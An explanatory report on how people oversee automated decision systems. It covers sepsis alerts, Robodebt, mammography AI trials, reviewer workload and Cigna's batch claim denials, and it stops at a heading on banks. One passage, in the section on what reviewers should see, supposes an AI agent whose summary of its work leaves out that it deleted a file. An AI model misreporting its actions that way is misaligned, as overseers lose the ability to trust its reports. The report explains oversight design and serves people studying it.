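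The nurses and doctors who received alerts had an embedded role in treatment, since no patient started antibiotics without their involvement. They could learn from experience that most alerts were false. But an alert that arrived after the antibiotics looked like a success in the patient's chart, and staff received no alert for a patient the model missed. The hospital's operations committee had the supervisory role and chose an alert threshold of 6 from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. That choice determined how many alerts staff received, but a committee can't tell from the number of alerts how many patients the model misses. Researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a separate definition of sepsis for every patient, including those without alerts.

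Later studies broadly agree about the first version of the Epic sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools three studies and puts its AUROC at 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Some of that variation comes from the patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and people with several conditions. Epic had developed the model on data from only three organisations.

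Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had tuned the new one. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. But the score at which it found 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss more sepsis cases if it copied Emory's threshold. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

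Even this careful study counts patients as having sepsis only if somebody ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so its results depend on what clinicians did. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, she counts as a patient without it, and a model that also missed it is scored as correct. An alert can also prompt the orders that later make it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that the new version did not add much to this effect. But all four health systems had previously used alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show how either version affected the rates.

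### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the same kind of fault can arise without machine learning. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) describes a programme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held records of their annual pay. The department spread each person's annual pay evenly across the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. This averaging replaced checks that staff had previously made.

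Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other half and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She reports all of this correctly. Her annual pay is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If that average rules out the benefit, the department concludes that she was never entitled to it and asks for A$6,500 back. The tax office's figure is accurate, and her reports add up to the same total. But averaging is right only for people with steady earnings, and the earnings of people who move on and off benefits often vary.

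By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and in 2020 the government cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

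Officials had a supervisory role, since notices went out by default and the government could have stopped them. Members of the appeals tribunal were the ones who looked closely at single cases, and they did see the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal struck down averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued until 2019. An appeal could clear one person's debt, but the method stayed in use, and the tribunal did not review the debts of people who never appealed.

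A count of the tribunal's decisions would have shown a pattern, but it might not have changed anything. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether Robodebt was legal, and the government expected the scheme to save billions of dollars. In the health-cost and sepsis cases, people lacked a comparison that would have exposed the fault. Better data practices can supply such missing evidence, but they cannot make an organisation use it. Many people knew of the fault in Robodebt, and those who could have stopped the scheme did not act.

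### Checking the data and the outcomes

All three systems used data collected for payments or tax. Insurers record costs to settle claims, hospitals enter sepsis codes to send bills, and the tax office collects annual pay to work out tax. An organisation can expose such mismatches by documenting where each piece of data came from, why it was collected, and what the system is supposed to predict. A reviewer who reads "annual pay, collected for tax" next to "fortnightly entitlement to benefit" has a reason to ask how the system gets from one to the other. The document only helps if the organisation assigns someone to ask before the system goes live.

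A label audit tests whether the labels mean what the developer thinks they mean. Independent experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or the system's output, and the organisation counts disagreements by type of case. For the sepsis model, doctors could have read a few hundred charts and compared their conclusions with the billing codes. Having people do this is better than applying a second automatic rule, because the standard criteria researchers now use for sepsis also agree imperfectly with doctors' reading of charts.

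Outcome checks have to include cases that nobody flagged. At Michigan, 1,709 of the 31,484 hospital stays without an alert (5.4%) involved sepsis. A random sample of 200 of those stays would have contained about 11 missed cases, none of which would have appeared in a review of alerts. Most hospitals could review a sample of this size, but even if 300 unflagged cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

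The same method would have given quick results for Robodebt. Suppose an auditor had compared 100 random notices with people's payslips and found 30 wrong. The true share of wrong notices would probably be between 21% and 39%. At 20,000 notices a week, even 21% would be about 4,200 wrong notices.

Breaking results down by group, which Gaube and colleagues assign to the systemic layer, can then show which groups the errors affect. The breakdown has to use the right outcome, as the health-cost case shows. Wong and colleagues compared the second sepsis model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied mainly with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major differences.

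### Alarms for drift

A drift alarm compares recent data with data from a period when the system worked acceptably. It can track inputs, such as the share of blood results that are missing, or outputs, such as the share of claims refused, and both are available the same day. It can also track accuracy, which is what the organisation cares about, but only once the outcomes are known.

Suppose an insurer's system decides 1,000 claims a day and normally refuses 10% of them. Chance alone makes the daily refusal rate vary, with a standard deviation of

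√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points.

If the insurer sets the alarm at three standard deviations, it sounds when the rate goes above about 13% or below about 7%. This gives one false alarm a year on average. An insurer that tracks 50 separate measures will get about one a week. If it tightens the limits to two standard deviations, it will get more than two a day, and staff who receive that many false alarms will probably start to ignore all alarms.

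An alarm on the overall refusal rate can also miss a serious fault in a small group. If the refusal rate doubles from 10% to 20% for a group that makes 5% of the claims, the overall rate rises only to 10.5%, well within the alarm's limits. The group makes about 50 claims a day, too few for a reliable daily alarm. Over a week it makes about 350, enough that a ten-point rise is more than six standard deviations above the normal rate. The insurer therefore needs a quick alarm for the whole system and slower ones for each group.

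None of this would have helped much with the three failures above, because the faults were there from the start. A drift alarm detects changes from an earlier period, so it is useful only if the system was sound then. If nobody has checked the outcomes from that period, a silent alarm may only mean that the system is still making the same mistakes.

In hospitals, the system can also cause drift by changing what clinicians do. They may order tests earlier because of an alert, which changes both the data the model receives and the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. Wong and colleagues write that this problem is widely recognised and has no standard solution. The cleanest test would have been to run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

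Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second. The 2026 validation shows that local checks are feasible and reveal large differences between sites. It did not measure the model's effect on deaths, so it doesn't show that local checks save lives. There is still little evidence that monitoring itself reduces harm.

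### Learning from overrides

Logging overrides is an easy way for an organisation to learn where its system fails. The log should record what the reviewer decided, her reason for any change, the output and its version, the information on her screen, and how long she looked at it. Without these details, the organisation can't tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one. The time matters because an approval made in four seconds is weak evidence that the output was right.

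Training the system on the reviewers' corrections can make it worse. In the earlier example of an insurer whose reviewers checked all 100,000 claims, two-thirds of their changes were errors. A developer who used the final decisions as training labels would have 6,400 wrong labels, compared with 4,000 if the reviewers had changed nothing. When the same reviewers checked only flagged claims, three-quarters of their corrections were right, so those would make better training data.

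Random mistakes in the labels mostly add noise, which a large enough dataset can partly average out. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If managers regularly pass over well-qualified applicants from one group, a hiring system trained on their overrides will learn to do the same, and its recommendations will seem to confirm the managers' judgement. The first sepsis model had a related problem because it learned from when clinicians acted and so reproduced their timing.

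Approvals can also mislead a developer, because a wrong output that a reviewer accepted looks like a success in the log. To avoid both problems, the organisation can send a random sample of overrides and approvals to a second expert who sees neither the system's output nor the first reviewer's decision. The developer then trains only on the cases the second expert has judged. This costs more than using the whole log, but it produces an estimate of the reviewers' catch rate and false override rate. The insurer needs both rates to decide whether reviewers should check claims at all.

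### When the truth is missing, late or off limits

Each of these checks compares the system's output with an outcome, and people may disagree about which outcome to use. A member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. An audit can show how much the results depend on the definition, but clinicians still have to choose one.

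Other outcomes exist but arrive late. If borrowers typically default 18 months after taking a loan, a fault that begins in January will not show in the default rate until the middle of the following year. The lender can look at missed payments in the first three months instead. That gives an earlier warning, but it replaces the outcome the lender cares about with a more convenient one, as happened with the health-cost software.

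Outcomes that a decision prevents are harder still. A lender can accept a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. If it lends A$5,000 to each of 200 applicants, and 20% default on the full amount, the test costs A$200,000 and estimates the default rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. Some lenders might think this worthwhile. A hospital can't withhold treatment at random to learn whether its patients were really ill, so it has to rely on natural variation, just as the bail study relied on differences between lenient and strict judges.

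Comparing results by group requires data on sensitive attributes, which privacy rules may restrict and many organisations never collect. The health-cost software was biased even though it did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias only because the hospital held patients' own reports of their race. An organisation without such records could ask a sample of people to volunteer the information, or guess each person's group from their name and address. However, volunteers may differ from everyone else, and wrong guesses tend to make a real gap look smaller.

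Some organisations have everything they need for these checks and still neglect them. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues call problems that begin with poor data and grow as later stages build on them "data cascades". They argue that developers undervalue work on data compared with work on models. The people who skip the data work often do not suffer the consequences. Epic chose to use billing codes during development, but hospital staff were the ones who then had to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

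## How can the design of the system make oversight work?

The insurer's reviewers reduced errors only when they checked just the flagged claims. A designer therefore influences how well oversight works, partly by choosing which cases reach a person.

### Which cases should the system pass on?

The classic deferral rule, Chow's reject rule, refers a case to a person when the expected loss from the system's own best decision is greater than the loss from a referral.

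Suppose an insurer's system estimates that a claim is valid with probability *q*. Let *R* be the cost of a wrongful refusal, *W* the cost of a wrongful payment and *c* the cost of a referral. Refusing the claim has an expected cost of *qR*, and paying it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*W*. The system refers the claim if the smaller of the two is still more than a referral would cost:

min[*qR*, (1 − *q*)*W*] > *c*.

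If a wrongful refusal costs $500, a wrongful payment $100 and a referral $30, the system refuses claims with less than a 6% chance of being valid, pays those with more than a 70% chance, and refers everything in between. Refusing a claim requires more certainty (94%) than paying one (70%) because a wrongful refusal does more harm.

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, although reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right in each case. The system then refers a case if its own expected error cost exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. In the following example, any error costs $100 and a review takes $5 of the reviewer's time. Reviewers are right 90% of the time on average, so Chow's rule puts the cost of every referral at $15.

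| Claim | System right | Reviewer right | System's expected error cost | Full cost of referral | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage with photographs | 80% | 95% | $20 | $10 | Refer | Refer |
| Rare medical treatment | 80% | 70% | $20 | $35 | Refer | Keep |
| Handwritten receipt | 92% | 99% | $8 | $6 | Keep | Refer |

To learn such a rule, a developer needs past cases with both the reviewers' decisions and the true outcomes. The estimates can go out of date when reviewers leave, or when the remaining ones start to see only difficult claims.

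Both methods also rely on the system's estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of error for a group of claims where its actual error rate is 30%. It will calculate an expected cost of $2 per claim instead of $30 and refer none of them to reviewers. Reviewers never see these claims, so their overrides can't reveal the mistake.

Checking the system's confidence across all claims may not reveal the mistake either. If the system assigns 98% confidence to each of 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But 15 of those 20 errors could be among 50 claims from a new clinic, an error rate of 30% for that clinic. The insurer can reduce this risk by sending reviewers any claims that look unlike the training data, however confident the system is, and having them check a random sample of the rest.

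A threshold that works on stored data may also need changing in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, and then on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, where its output did not affect care. The live data differed enough that the threshold needed resetting.

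### Two ways of sorting mammograms

Breast screening provides the best evidence on whether this kind of sorting works. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about one in 200 leads to a cancer diagnosis. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI determined which mammograms received a second reading, and screening found more cancers with less reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading. They were also to recall every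 woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the baggage-screening game, and a radiologist who sees a high score knows that cancer is less rare among such examinations. Hernström and colleagues hoped that seeing the scores would lead radiologists to miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

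The German PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every mammogram and used AI to change the information they saw (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this at first. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The software made no prediction for the remaining 42% or so.

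The table compares each form of AI support with standard reading by two radiologists. The PRAIM rates are the researchers' adjusted estimates.

| | MASAI with AI | MASAI standard | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

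Neither study found a statistically significant difference in recalls. In MASAI, 76 more women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer at screening, and only seven more had a false alarm. Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled just 39% of the women in the software's highest risk group, so they did not simply follow the software.

MASAI changed the number of readers, the information on the screen and the instructions at once, so it can't show which change helped. The radiologists also knew which procedure they were using. Only 16 radiologists took part, most of them highly experienced, and the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. The 44% saving is in readings rather than hours, and comes from dropping the second reader. American mammograms typically have only one reader, so it is uncertain whether the results would apply there (commentary in Diagnostic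 Imaging, 2026).

PRAIM covered a wider range of conditions, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, but it did not assign examinations at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. As a result, cancers were more common among the examinations read without AI, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

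The study's correction gave most weight to radiologists who used both viewers for similar examinations. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported advantage depends on it. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed such a correction. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

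### The alert and the normal tag

The safety alerts provide more direct evidence of how the PRAIM design helped. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts seen. Those diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women concerned had cancer.

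The normal tag could make radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. Even so, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. Cancers this rare are probably easy to miss.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations and recalled 15% fewer women than under standard reading, but still found 17% more cancers. This would have been true deferral, whereas in the actual study two people read every mammogram. Under deferral, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers, each of which took about 15,000 readings and 95 recalls to find. The calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked.

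### Did earlier detection prevent later cancers?

Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if treatment starts in time to make a difference. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. A better screening method should result in fewer interval cancers.

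*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports MASAI's final results after at least two years of follow-up. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard group had 1.76. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, a reduction of 12%.

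ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a reduction caused by the AI. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's actual aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

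Screening found 80.5% of all known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Most of that improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of those but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers. Apart from any difference due to chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up ended or not at all. Later screening rounds could help to distinguish the two.

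Many of the 76 extra cancers found at screening may have mattered, since 53 were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. In PRAIM, by contrast, most of the increase was in cancers confined to the ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. MASAI therefore supports using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader, but the evidence that this spares women later cancers is still weak.

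### What should the reviewer see?

Once a case reaches a person, the screen can help her judge it or lead her towards the system's answer. A probability such as "92% confident" is hard to act on and may be wrong. A count of past results is more useful, such as "an audit found 12 mistakes among the last 100 refusals with this score". PRAIM's software showed uncertainty even more simply, by giving no prediction for unclear examinations, so radiologists had no answer to rely on.

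Explanations help most when they contain something the reviewer can check. If a system refuses an insurance claim on the grounds that the policy lapsed in March, she can look up the March payment. If the reason given is that "the pattern of treatment is unusual", she can only judge whether it sounds reasonable, which it might even if the refusal is wrong. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to judge what is there. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, research on explanations has had mixed success in improving the joint performance of people and AI.

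The system produces its own explanations, so the reviewer also needs evidence from another source. An AI agent's summary of its work may not mention that it deleted a file, but a log kept by a separate program would record the deletion. In Allegheny County, access to the original records helped screeners recognise wrong risk scores.

Asking people for their own judgement first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. PRAIM's safety alert also came after the radiologist's own judgement, but it helped radiologists find cancers. The results may differ because the alert appeared only when the radiologist and the software disagreed, on fewer than 1% of examinations, while participants in the heart-sound experiment saw an answer every time, from a tool that was failing. PRAIM had no comparison group that saw the alert before reading, so its results can't show whether the order helped.

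A delay before a consequential action can also help if somebody uses the time. Suppose a bank holds large transfers to new accounts for a day and sends the customer a message. If 1% of these transfers are wrong, each wrong transfer would cost $2,000, and customers catch half of them, the delay saves an average of $10 per transfer. The delay is worthwhile if waiting a day costs the average customer less than that. An "approve" button that stays locked for ten seconds gives the reviewer no new evidence, and a busy reviewer will probably spend the time on something else. Some decisions, such as starting treatment for sepsis, can't wait.

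### The traffic-light trial

The team that found AI-trained physicians following faulty advice has since tested a remedy. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to one of two screens. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

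The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues, called nudges. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The second showed an accuracy rating for each recommendation, as a number and a red, amber or green light. This rating was based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Blinded assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning, as in the team's first trial. Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three cases with faulty advice, it would be about 15 points on each. The improvement is useful, though the interval also allows for a much smaller one.

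The result doesn't show which cue worked. The second cue directed the physicians' attention but also gave them a second opinion on each recommendation, so they could have improved simply by trusting the light. To show that the cue made them think more carefully, a trial would need to compare their scores with those they would have got by following the light alone.

In practice, the benefit depends on whether the checking models make the same mistakes as the model they check. Suppose the main model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and the checkers wrongly warn about 9 of the 90 correct answers. If they catch 8 of the 10 errors, a green light is wrong about 2% of the time. If they catch only 3, it is wrong about 8% of the time, hardly better than the 10% error rate without a light. Checkers may spot errors planted by researchers more easily than a model's own errors, because models trained on similar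 data may share the same gaps.

The benchmark cue, a published accuracy figure, can also make a later decline harder to notice, as it may have done in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital would do better to show the system's recent accuracy on its own patients.

### The overseer's job

Even a well-designed screen won't help much if the person using it has stopped caring about the task. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

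Many participants tried to check every test one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that gave them a reason to look at particular tests. Some learned where the AI was weak and looked for points it had wrongly awarded, some focused on borderline grades, and some picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Picking enjoyable tests may keep people motivated, but it could leave the worst errors unchecked unless the system also selects cases by risk.

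In discussions afterwards, participants said they wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached decisions, to make a meaningful contribution, and to exchange views with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on what makes work satisfying to produce 12 considerations for designing oversight screens. The considerations fall under five qualities of good work: it should be stimulating, let people build mastery, give them autonomy, connect them with others and place tolerable demands on them. Participants did the task only briefly, so the workshops couldn't show how people feel after doing it for months.

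*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and gave feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors had enough freedom and could mostly cope with the workload, but they found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students and from each other, and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. In the last weeks, the researchers made six changes to the screen. A filter made the work more stimulating by letting tutors choose which conversations to focus on, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community.

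But the tutors remained unsure, with good reason, whether their work mattered. The team used their feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before students saw any changes based on it. The researchers conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's work and its effects. With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these problems are. It also didn't measure whether more satisfied tutors caught more of the assistant's errors.

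The MASAI radiologists had more direct feedback, because they learned what happened to the women they recalled. Detection was 20% higher with AI than in the standard group among the trial's first 80,000 women, and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may have grown because the radiologists learned through this feedback to work with the AI and trust it. The feedback was incomplete, however, since a missed cancer might not surface for two years.

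### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

A designer can also restrict what a system can do, to limit the harm it causes before anyone notices a fault. Langer and colleagues mention such operational constraints among the measures a provider can build into a system. The strictest constraint is a list of permitted actions. An insurer's AI agent might be able to read claims and draft letters but have no access to the program that sends them. This is safer than instructing the agent not to send letters, because the agent could ignore or misread an instruction.

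Caps work in a similar way. Suppose an insurer lets its system pay claims of up to $500 without approval. A fault could still cost any amount, because the system could pay any number of claims. If the insurer also caps total payments at $30,000 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days can cost at most $90,000. The daily cap should be a little higher than the total on a busy day, so that it rarely stops valid payments.

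A hospital could likewise cap both the size of each dose and the total over 24 hours. Some patients need more than the usual maximum, so the hospital needs somebody with the authority and knowledge to lift the cap. Caps also only prevent amounts that are too high. An insurance system that wrongly refuses every claim will never exceed its spending limit, so the insurer needs a separate rule, such as holding all further refusals once the day's total is unusually high.

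Making actions reversible gives people more time to find a mistake. A system can move a file to an archive before deleting it, or send a customer a provisional decision before the final one. The time allowed for reversal has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. If an organisation audits its system once a week, keeping deleted files for 24 hours will not save most of them, while keeping them for 30 days probably will. The effects of some decisions become irreversible before the decisions themselves do. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal after a month, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

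A safe fallback handles the cases the system can't. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group, and two radiologists read these in the standard way. This was easy to arrange because they made up fewer than 1% of the group's examinations. If the software had failed completely, returning to the standard procedure would have required about 80% more readings from the radiologists. A screening programme that had used the AI to cut its staff could not do that quickly. It could let mammograms wait for a few days, but a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in the brain would need radiologists available at once.

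## What must the organisation around the overseer provide?

Staff shortages weaken everyday review as well as emergency cover, but reviewers need more from their organisation than adequate staffing. An insurer can give its reviewers good evidence and the formal right to overturn any refusal, yet leave them unable to use either.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that organisations often wrongly assume that reviewers can override the system, know what to do and want to reduce the risk. The cases below all come from the EDPS.

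| What was missing | Case |
|---|---|
| Time | Contractors' staff had seconds to judge each social-media post that software had flagged as harmful |
| Authority | Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a profile of each job seeker, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
| Competence | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
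| Incentives | Targets for Robodebt staff in Australia rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy |
| Independence | Britain's exam regulator answered statisticians who offered to review its grading algorithm with non-disclosure agreements |

One gap can make everything else useless. A well-trained adviser with a light caseload still can't correct a profile if her manager forbids it.

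### How workload turns review into a signature

Suppose an insurer's system recommends refusing 400 claims a day, and one reviewer has seven hours to confirm or overturn them. That gives her 63 seconds a claim. If it takes six minutes to read a file properly, she can read 70 files and must sign the other 330 unread. If she catches 60% of the errors in the files she reads and none in the rest, she catches 10.5% of the errors overall.

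The number of reviewers the insurer needs is

claims per day × minutes per claim / working minutes per reviewer,

which here is 400 × 6 / 420, or about 5.7. With one reviewer instead of six, better training makes little difference. Training that raised her catch rate on the files she reads to 80% would bring the overall rate to 14%. A second reviewer with no extra training would bring it to 21%.

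In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time, productivity targets and the approval of superiors make it rational for officials to rely on a system's output. If so, warning officials about automation bias won't change much while the targets stay the same.

Staff may also serve the organisation's interests without being told to. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. The participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

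### Batch denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for it, a simple matching rule that needs no machine learning. According to internal documents and former employees, the system turned down claims that didn't match, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

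In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 72 doctors working full time for the two months.

The costs explain why Cigna didn't hire people to review the claims one by one. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which goes to a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than the reported cost of an ordinary denial, so the saving seems to have depended on nobody reviewing each claim.

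Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If patients with wrongful denials were no more likely to appeal than others, appeals could correct at most one wrongful denial in 20.

Appeals data can also overstate how often refusals are wrong. A congressional committee found that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, as ProPublica later reported, so Cigna or an outside reviewer overturned roughly 16% of all the refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate can't be applied to the refusals that nobody appealed. These refusals also came before treatment, whereas Cigna says that PxDx reviews come after it.

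Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them.

### What the courts have decided

Six policyholders sued Cigna in California, arguing that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

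At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore establishes what would follow if Cigna's doctors signed denials without reading them, but not whether they did. The judge sided with Cigna on one question of fact, finding no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They say their plan documents promised that clinicians would make these decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

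| | Cigna (PxDx) | UnitedHealth (nH Predict) |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Doctors signed automated denials without reading the files | The company used the tool where its plans promised a clinician's decision |
| Company's answer | Denies breaking federal benefits law, and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" | Says it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage |
| Main rulings | Some claims may proceed; three plaintiffs' cases did not involve PxDx | Some claims may proceed; the company must hand over a wide range of documents |
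| Position in August 2026 | Both sides were still gathering evidence | The parties were disputing whether the company could add a defence |

Cigna's answer comes from its 2025 response to the complaint, and UnitedHealth's from a spokesperson whom Becker’s quotes in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Neither case had reached a decision on the merits by August 2026. In the Cigna case, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply for class-action status. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs accuse the company of raising its new defence too late in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

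UnitedHealth must produce records of how it evaluated and paid its care coordinators and medical directors, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those records could show whether staff had a reason to follow the tool, which a doctor's name on a decision can't show.

### How banks control their models

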